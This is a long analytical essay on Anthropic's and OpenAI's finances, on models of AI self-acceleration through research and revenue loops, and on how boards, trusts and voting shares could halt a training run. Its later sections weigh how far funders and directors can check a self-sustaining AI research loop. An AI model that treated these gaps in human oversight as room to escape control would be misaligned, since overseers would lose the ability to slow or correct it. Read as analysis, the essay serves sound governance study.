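To keep financing itself, Anthropic would need its revenue to keep pace with its plans. It spent roughly $22 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, if the leaked projection of its 2025 revenue was about right. Quadrupling its compute again, in line with the trend in You's analysis, would cost about $87 billion. With other costs at 27% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $119 billion, so its revenue would have to grow by around 24% a quarter. If revenue grew by only 14% a quarter, it could still pay for more than three times as much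 compute as the year before.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year, it would not cover the company's signed commitments. From October 2026 to the end of 2030, it would leave about $210 billion after other costs, less than half of the $448 billion due. Revenue growth of about 8% a quarter would cover the total, although Anthropic might need savings or loans in years when payments exceeded revenue. That rate is modest compared with Anthropic's recent growth, but it would have to continue for more than four years.

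Anthropic's savings give it more time. The $210 billion and the $131 billion it had on hand come to $341 billion, and the November sale added as much as $81 billion. If Anthropic received all the proceeds of that sale, the gap by the end of 2030 would be only about $26 billion, even with no revenue growth.

OpenAI, by contrast, had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion, which was almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported in November 2026. Its costs on that measure were therefore about $20.9 billion, more than twice its revenue.

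Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown to about $50 billion by the end of November but had barely changed in two months. OpenAI disputed the impression this gave and called its business "rapidly growing". At its third-quarter rate of spending, the company would need about $84 billion a year in revenue to break even.

So OpenAI's revenue does not pay for growth or future commitments either. The $11 billion it had raised by early November would cover about three months of losses at the same rate. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover almost three years if OpenAI received all of it and the losses stopped growing. If investors refused new money in late 2026, that would therefore not stop OpenAI's next training run, but it would start to limit the company's plans well before the end of the decade.

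If OpenAI lost all outside funding, it would probably shrink but not close. Serving customers probably takes a larger share of its revenue than the 15% at Anthropic, because far more people use its products for free. Even if that share were 50%, OpenAI would have about $5 billion a quarter left for staff, research and other costs. It would have to give up much of its research and could fall behind companies that still had money.

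### What customers can do

A developer depends more on its customers once it no longer needs investors. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use and can often leave at short notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its compute even if their usage falls.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on compute than its customers have committed to spend on its services. Kahn reported that at the end of June, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to provide, less than it earned in the second quarter. That would cover about 15% of the compute payments due in the year to September 2027, and some of the $10.8 billion may be for services in later years. Anthropic told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

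So far customers have mostly stayed and spent more. Rijo reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which on the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much. But the rate can be this high even if many customers leave. It would be the same if a third of the earlier customers had left and the rest were spending 13.5 times as much.

Judging by the number of customers, no single buyer seems able to dictate terms. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had brought in more than $10 million. Customers have power because many of them could easily leave at once, for instance if a rival released a better model.

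There were signs of this in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion, after growing by $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors called it the first quarter in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz thought customers had disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and worried about data retention with another model, Fable. Businesses that object to how a supplier keeps their data can force it to change its terms, but they have not used that influence to ask for smaller training runs.

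Customers can also bargain over price. Anthropic lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts, which was small relative to its revenue of $17.0 billion, but without that loss revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. If competition forced prices down by 20% and customers used the same amount, annual revenue at the third-quarter rate would fall from $67.8 billion to $54.3 billion, but compute costs would not fall.

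Anthropic has responded by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a non-cancellable minimum payment. If enough customers accept, Anthropic's income will become more predictable and lenders may trust the company more, but it will earn less from each unit of compute.

Even a large loss of customers would take time to limit training. If Anthropic's revenue fell by 20% for a year and its other costs fell in proportion, it would be about $30 billion short of the commitments due by September 2027 and could pay the difference from savings. It could not cancel its contracts for the computers that had been serving the lost customers, so it could use those computers for research. Research compute could therefore rise as sales fell, until Anthropic's savings ran low or it had to give up some of the capacity.

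## Whether reinvested revenue can make growth explosive

So far Anthropic's revenue has grown roughly as fast as its spending on compute. Growth of this kind could slow as a company gets larger, continue at a steady rate, or keep speeding up, which economists call explosive growth. The outcome depends largely on how much more a company earns when it has more compute.

### An invented company that reinvests everything

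The following model is only an illustration. A company spends all its income on compute. If this year's budget is B, next year's is

2 × Bᵇ.

The exponent b is an elasticity, so a budget 1% larger this year makes next year's budget about b% larger. The company starts with a budget of 10.

| Year | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 20 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 40 | 127 |
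| 3 | 17.6 | 80 | 666 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 160 | 4,890 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 320 | 53,500 |

When b is 0.8, the budget levels off at 32, because 32 to the power 0.8 is 16, and twice 16 is 32. When b is 1, the budget doubles every year, which the company in Amodei's example could have managed without investors. When b is 1.2, the budget roughly triples in the first year and grows elevenfold in the fifth.

One year of fast growth is weak evidence about b. A company could double its budget from 10 to 20 with b at 0.8 if its products were profitable enough to raise the multiplier from 2 to 3.17. It could also do so with b at 1.2 and a multiplier of 1.26. A year later the two budgets would still be fairly close, at about 35 and 46, but the first would eventually level off at 320 and the second would keep accelerating.

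### The research loop and the revenue loops

Real developers also spend money on research, which lets them get more out of each chip. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models both effects. In its research loop, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a developer can train a more capable model on the same chips. That model then helps researchers find the next improvement. Algorithmic progress has been large. By 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700. But improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

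The revenue loops together make up the reinvestment loop. A developer can spend income from a more capable model on a larger training run or more data, which raise capability directly. It can also spend the income on compute for experiments or for running AI systems as researchers, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Growth in algorithmic efficiency keeps speeding up without help from outside when the loops together exceed one:

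p·c / (1 − s) + y·(t + d) + y·c·(x + i) / (1 − s) > 1

Each letter is the percentage change in the last column caused by a 1% increase in the middle one.

| Symbol | A 1% increase in | changes |
|---|---|---|
| s | efficiency of existing algorithms | the pace of algorithmic improvement |
| p | AI capability | the pace of algorithmic improvement |
| c | efficiency of existing algorithms | AI capability |
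| y | AI capability | output |
| t | training compute | AI capability |
| d | data | AI capability |
| x | compute for experiments | the pace of algorithmic improvement |
| i | compute for running AI researchers | the pace of algorithmic improvement |

The first term is the research loop. The second and third cover money spent on training and data and money spent on research, respectively. The value of s must be below 1. A lower value means that ideas get harder to find more quickly and that the loops that depend on research are weaker. The formula also assumes that 1% more output pays for 1% more new compute and data.

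"Output" can mean the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. Cunningham and colleagues think the company-level effects are "self-evidently already occurring". They also suggest a third meaning, the company's whole budget, including money from investors. The loop then works the same way whether customers or investors provide the money, as long as more capable models bring in more of it.

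### How strong the loops are

Cunningham and colleagues quantified only the research loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that AI would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differed by one point.

The economists compared this threshold of 15% per point with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be below 9%, but the economists also think the return has been rising.

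An experiment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives another reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars per run helped little. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns to spending on them fell more slowly. A developer that spent its growing revenue mainly on more copies of such agents might therefore make little extra progress.

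Other estimates make acceleration look more likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite work in which a 1% increase in research effort raised algorithmic efficiency by 1.2% to 1.9% in the long run. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. That calculation assumes full automation, while the 9% comes from a period when people still did much of the work.

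It also assumes that more AI researchers can substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than one of the field's best scientists. More efficient algorithms can provide more AI researchers of current ability, but some problems may require more capable ones.

Cunningham and colleagues did not estimate the revenue loops, which they expected to be slower than the research loop, and they lacked figures for most of the elasticities. Invented values show why the omission matters. If s is 0.5, p is 0.3 and c is 1, the research loop is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, roughly the ratio of 9% to 15%, and it fades on its own. If y is 0.2, t is 1, d is 0.1, x is 0.3 and i is 0.2, money spent on training and data adds 0.22 and money spent on research adds 0.20. The total is then 1.02,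 and growth keeps speeding up. If y were only 0.1, with the other values unchanged, the total would be 0.81 and growth would slow down.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how strong the link to revenue would have to be. Cunningham and colleagues set t to 6.5. If the research loop supplies 0.6, the revenue loop through training compute must supply the other 0.4, so y has to be about 0.06. Each extra point on the index would then have to raise a developer's revenue by about 6%, which compounds to a little more than 2.5-fold over 16 points.

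Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that. Its annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about ten times its revenue for the whole of 2025. If its models gained 16 points over a similar period, the revenue loop would be strong enough even if better models explained only about two-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Better models may have explained less than that, since businesses were also learning to use abilities that models already had, and some customers came from rivals. But the calculation is a good reason not to treat the 9% result as evidence that reinvestment is harmless.

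### Several loops at different speeds

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result. In their model, progress in one field of research, such as software, can speed up progress in another, such as computer hardware, and higher output pays for more research in both. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

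Two fields can accelerate together even when neither could alone. For example, 1% better software might speed up software improvement by 0.6% and hardware improvement by 0.5%, while 1% better hardware speeds up hardware improvement by 0.6% and software improvement by 0.5%. If one field stood still, the other's growth rate would fall. But when both are 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, so their growth rates rise. When the effects differ between fields, the combined strength of all the loops is given by the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities, and growth accelerates if it is greater than 1.

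In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assumed that software research was fully automated and that 5% of research in other fields was automated. Their model reached a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. This happened even though AI could not yet do some tasks, as long as automation spread quickly enough.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a singularity is harder to reach than such equations suggest, because the time each loop takes must shrink towards zero. The hypothetical company with b at 1.2 takes a year per loop, so its budget eventually passes any given level but never becomes infinite. Ord expects a period of very fast growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the loop.

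The revenue loop's main weakness is that it is slow. A developer has to train a model, sell it, collect the money, order chips and wait for someone to build a data centre. An improved algorithm can be used in further research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out, although large training runs can still take three months or more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives five to 20 years for the loops outside software to have their full effect, compared with a few months for the software loop. If each trip round a loop doubled the result, a three-month loop would multiply it by 16 in a year, and a two-year loop by only 1.41.

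Developers can shorten the revenue loop by ordering computers before they have earned the money to pay for them, as Anthropic has done with its compute commitments. Lenders and suppliers make this possible, so a developer that wants the fastest loop may still need them after its revenue covers its costs.

### How GATE decides what to invest

Cunningham and colleagues assume in their formula that investment rises in step with output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, treats investment as a choice. Each year, an imaginary social planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, data centres, research and ordinary capital, to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption. Investment increases effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI can then do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which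 raises output and gives the planner more to invest and more reason to invest it.

Several things limit the planner. Building chip factories and data centres quickly costs more than building them slowly. Hardware can only become so efficient, and computers need energy and give off heat. Work that AI cannot yet do becomes a bottleneck. Users can also make the planner unsure how much compute it takes to automate a given share of work, which tends to lower investment. Another setting makes the planner spend too little on research because it ignores some of the wider benefits.

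In GATE, a planner decides how much to invest. Epoch AI chose this design to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Because the model has no investors, lenders or managers, it can estimate how much investment would be worthwhile for society, but not whether private funders would provide it or whether a company with its own money would invest more. If the planner invested trillions, that would suggest only that funders had good reason to pay, provided they could collect enough of the benefit.

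### Whether revenue keeps up with capability

The loops through revenue work only if customers pay more for better models. For a time, their spending grew at an increasing rate. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year and was becoming a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold.

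Growth had slowed by autumn. Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 47% equals about 4.7-fold a year, less than half its earlier rate, and OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months. A shortage of compute to serve customers could explain one or two slow quarters. But tenfold annual growth could not last long in any case. At that pace, Anthropic's revenue would rise from its third-quarter rate to more than $6 trillion a year within two years, which customers could pay only if AI had already transformed much of the economy.

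Developers can grow quickly while they are small compared with the economy, but to keep doing so they will eventually need their customers to become much richer too. There is little sign of that yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

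The abilities that speed up AI research may also differ from the ones customers want. AI improves most easily at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster. A developer's research could therefore accelerate without strengthening the revenue loop, because its models might improve only slowly at work for law firms or hospitals.

### Competition and the price of compute

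A developer can reinvest its profits only if competitors do not force its prices down to its costs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheaper models anyone can download have often matched the leading models in less than a year. Whether the leader keeps an advantage depends on what customers value. Customers who want a coding assistant to get short tasks right will see less difference between models as they all approach 100% accuracy, but those who want it to work alone on ever longer projects may keep paying for the best one.

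Under a standard scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much training compute, unless algorithms or hardware improve. Few customers would pay 90 times as much for half the errors, so if a developer relied on larger training runs alone, its revenue would probably lag behind its costs.

Lower margins slow explosive growth but do not necessarily stop it. If competition halved the hypothetical company's earnings, the multiplier would fall from 2 to 1. The company's budget would then stay at 10 if b were 1 and shrink if b were 0.8. If b were 1.2, its growth would still accelerate, but the budget would reach only about 308 in the fifth year instead of 53,500.

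The price of compute affects b itself. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a growing company can buy more chips without raising their price much. This is reasonable for a small buyer, but Anthropic is no longer small. If each 1% more compute that a company bought raised the price by q%, the effective exponent would be

b / (1 + q).

If b is 1.2, a q of 0.25 would lower it to 0.96, and the budget would eventually stop growing. Anthropic's high payments for short-term compute suggest that q has recently been above zero, though nobody has published an estimate.

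Supply limits the whole industry more than any one company. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A developer that grows faster than this has to take capacity from others or outbid them for it. Local opposition has also made sites harder to find, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Reinvested revenue would have to overcome these limits to make the industry's growth explosive, although one company might accelerate for a while by taking capacity from its rivals.

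### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November 2026, after 11 weeks of work with the company's staff and internal data. The report gives evidence on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

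This result is quite sensitive to the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's models scored better on these tests than the earlier figures implied, or other companies had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that publicly available models were also getting harder to measure.

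METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully improve themselves less than a year away.

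Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without extra inputs from outside the loop, and a doubling of pace is not yet enough to show that. Anthropic was also adding research compute very quickly during the same months. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. METR's point about training compute does not settle this, because experiments use most of a developer's research compute. Final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

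Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubled the effective amount of labour and nothing else changed, progress would be 1.46 times as fast. Doubling research compute as well would make progress twice as fast. When Tadepalli accounts for the additional compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

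This correction makes money more important. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic could not have doubled its pace without much more research compute, so anyone able to limit that compute would have had real influence over the pace. But by the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was paying for the compute from its own revenue.

### What a refusal can do in a fast loop

In the invented company, how long a refusal delays growth depends on b. If funders halve the company's budget at the start, the delay is more than two years when b is 0.8, one year when b is 1, and about eight months when b is 1.2. At that last value, halving the budget in the second year causes a delay of about six months, and halving it in the fourth year causes a delay of four months.

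This four-month delay would prevent a lot of growth, because the budget is by then multiplying about elevenfold a year. But people who want to test a model, write a law or prepare hospitals for cyberattacks need calendar time, and each refusal would give them less of it. A funder who withheld a fixed sum would have even less effect. Withholding 5 from the original budget of 10 delays the company by eight months, but withholding 5 from the second year's budget of 127 delays it by only about ten days.

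Outsiders also need time to find out what is happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, although the risk of catastrophe was still low. The review came out on 5 November. If Anthropic had been progressing at twice its old pace, it would by then have made as much progress since mid-July as it used to make in more than seven months, and a lender who relied on public reports would have been judging the company on outdated information.

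Investors could still make a difference if the loops were only just strong enough to sustain acceleration. In the earlier example, the total was 1.02 when y was 0.2. If half of that response came from investors giving more money to companies with better models, and they stopped doing so, y would fall to 0.1 and the total to 0.81, so the acceleration would fade. If the whole response came from customers, a refusal by investors would have no effect.

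A research loop that exceeded one without help from revenue would be much harder for funders to stop. The developer could keep improving its algorithms on the computers it already had, and would only need to keep paying for them. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Anthropic's revenue already covers its present cash costs, so its investors could not stop such a loop by refusing to pay for growth. Slowing it would require power over how the company used its existing computers, for example through a law.

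Algorithms may not be able to advance so far without more compute. Many improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, so researchers may need ever larger computers to benefit from new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10 and efficiency at 100, capability is 100. Making the algorithms ten times more efficient changes nothing, but doubling the compute raises capability to 400. In that case, a developer would soon need more money, and outside budget checks would again do much to limit scaling.

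Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers simply because developers kept buying larger ones. With a fixed amount of compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs. No leading developer has held its compute fixed for long. Anthropic has little need to, since lenders have already committed the money for computers due to arrive from 2027.

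## Who can overrule the people in charge: boards, trusts and voting shares

Owners who can no longer withhold money may still be able to vote. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive or refuse to approve a large project. In principle, these rights could replace a lost budget check.

But Anthropic's investors gave up some of their rights as the company grew richer. Before the November 2026 share sale, holders of preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under earlier versions of the charter, some decisions also needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the founders control of most votes, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting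 Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

Anthropic did not urgently need money at the time, which probably weakened the investors' position. But founders often get such control even when they need money. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

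### Anthropic's five classes of stock

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
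| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for doing so. The company created the trust to provide that accountability.

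The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. It holds the single Class T share, which does not expire and allows the trust to elect four of the seven directors. In October the trustees were the global health executive Neil Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one place empty. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

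The founders' single Class F share decides almost everything else that shareholders vote on, including the other three directors. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company but control just over half of its general votes. Selling more stock does not dilute that control. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F share follows the Class A vote. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

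Two charities have also irrevocably given Amodei personally the right to vote their shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). These votes would matter most if the founders disagreed or lost Class F.

The trust does not fully control one of its four seats. When it fills that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's decision and put it to an employee vote, 凤凰网 reported, citing TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the board.

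The trust can therefore choose three directors freely, the founders choose three, and the choice of the seventh may depend on the staff. This is probably part of why Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, and many also own ordinary shares whose value depends on growth, so they may not favour a director who wants to slow training.

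### Dismissing the chief executive or weakening the trust

A majority of the board can dismiss Amodei. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could do it without any founder's support, and the founders could not vote those four out.

That majority has rarely existed. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in late October, which left three directors from the trust and three others, including the two Amodeis. Under the charter before the share sale, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, so a tie would have left him in place, but he could have broken a tie over a training run himself. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

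It is less clear who could take the trust's powers away. The trust's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision that *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) called a "failsafe". A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to do this. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the threshold rose from 75% to 85% of voting stock in late 2024, and that three-quarters of the board also had to agree.

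In October 2026, loops found no such override in the latest charter and concluded that it must be in the separate trust agreement. Amazon and Google are now less of a threat because Class N stock generally has no votes. If an 85% threshold still applied to all general votes, nobody could reach it without the founders, who would need about 70% of the Class A votes as well as their own.

Ordinary shareholders can do very little to overrule the people in charge. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders will not normally be able to change the result of a vote, including the election of directors. They can go to court, but Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that to enforce the trust agreement, an outside investor or group must hold 10% of the relevant voting shares for at least a year and keep them throughout the case. If those shares made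 up three-quarters of the company, 10% of them would have cost about $110 billion at the offer price.

Delaware law sets a lower barrier for suits to enforce the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance interests. If the company is listed, shareholders can sue if they own at least 2% of it or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. But a court will usually accept any balance that informed directors with no personal stake could reasonably have chosen, so a shareholder would find it about as hard to win a case for slower training as for faster training.

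Anthropic's owners will not gain control simply because the founders eventually leave. When the founders lose Class F, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Public shareholders could then elect some directors, but they could not replace all of those directors in one year, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

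### OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI also turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. Formally, this gives the foundation more power than Anthropic's trust, because no one else appoints directors. The foundation could replace the whole board at once, and the new directors could dismiss Sam Altman.

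Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the foundation, but no right to choose directors. Its influence comes mainly from contracts, under which OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and Microsoft kept rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032. OpenAI has sold a lot of stock since then, so both percentages have probably fallen, but the foundation's control of the board does not depend on its percentage.

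The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring because they supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and it can require safety measures. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that these measures can include halting the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

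The greatest weakness is that many people sit on both boards, so when they met as the foundation they would have to overrule their own decisions at the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the first. The foundation added Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The two independent directors can raise concerns, but they need their colleagues' support to replace anyone.

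The November 2023 dispute at OpenAI is a reason to doubt that a formal right to dismiss the chief executive is enough. The foundation still has much the same right, and the company still depends on its staff, suppliers and investors.

### Founder control at Meta and Alphabet

Founders at older technology companies face fewer formal limits on their power. Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and can replace any director who opposes him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a little over half of Alphabet's votes between them, although neither has run the company since 2019. Alphabet's board can dismiss its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but would struggle to keep him out if both founders wanted him back.

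The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares the Anthropic founders' position with Zuckerberg's. The comparison holds for most shareholder votes but not for the board, because the Anthropic founders have a trust above them and Zuckerberg does not. Meta's cost cuts in 2022 and 2023 followed pressure from the stock market, not a shareholder vote.

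### A director who wants to stop a training run

Suppose a director at Anthropic believes that a large training run should wait until the company has better safeguards. The director can ask questions, inspect the company's records and press for a vote, but cannot block the run alone.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Sharma explains that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model's development or release can go ahead. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that the model adds little to the risk rivals already create, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the assessment.

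In such a case the trustees could block the run even if the board approved it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that they can also demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But these powers come from a policy that the company wrote and can change, as it did when it removed its commitment to pause.

If the exception does not apply, the director needs a majority of the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the directors to decide what to do about a dangerous model. The directors don't strictly need such a rule, because Delaware law puts a company's business under its board's direction. Four directors on a full board could order Amodei to stop the run and dismiss him if he refused.

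The trust could help only slowly. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's prospectus rules out any authority for the trustees over daily management or strategy. The trustees could replace directors who voted to continue, though the nominating committee might contest one of the seats. Before the share sale, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions. loops gives the examples of handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares, but the trustees would not learn of a new training run from notice of either.

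The directors' legal duties would protect a decision to stop more than they would require one. Directors of a public benefit corporation can put safety ahead of profit with little risk of losing a lawsuit. But they could also conclude from the same evidence that Anthropic should continue because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. A court would probably accept either decision.

A director at OpenAI would have a stronger legal argument, because the company's directors are not allowed to weigh shareholders' profits against safety. The director could ask the company's board for a vote or take the concern to Kolter's committee. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, which comes after training. Its members could argue that their authority over development and safety measures also covers training, but management might dispute this. If it did, the foundation's board could settle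 the matter by replacing the company's directors.

At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and makes recommendations, then Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee that meets only occasionally may depend on the same managers to tell it about a release it should stop.

### What the halt would cost

Sharma suggests that before boards approve a launch, they ask their finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay. Anthropic's published figures allow a rough version of that calculation for a training run.

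About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, or $17.2 billion in an average 90 days. Anthropic would owe nearly all of this whether or not the run went ahead, but most of the computers would remain useful. If research takes 73% of the compute, as it did in the first half of 2026, and the halted run would have used a tenth of that, the idle share would cost about $1.3 billion over 90 days. Anthropic could reduce this by using the chips for customers or other experiments.

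Lost sales would probably cost more. If the delay stopped growth for one quarter, and revenue would otherwise have grown by 14% a quarter (roughly the rate Anthropic needs to cover its first year of commitments), revenue over the year would be about $12 billion lower. After subtracting the other costs that would fall with revenue, Anthropic would be about $8.5 billion worse off.

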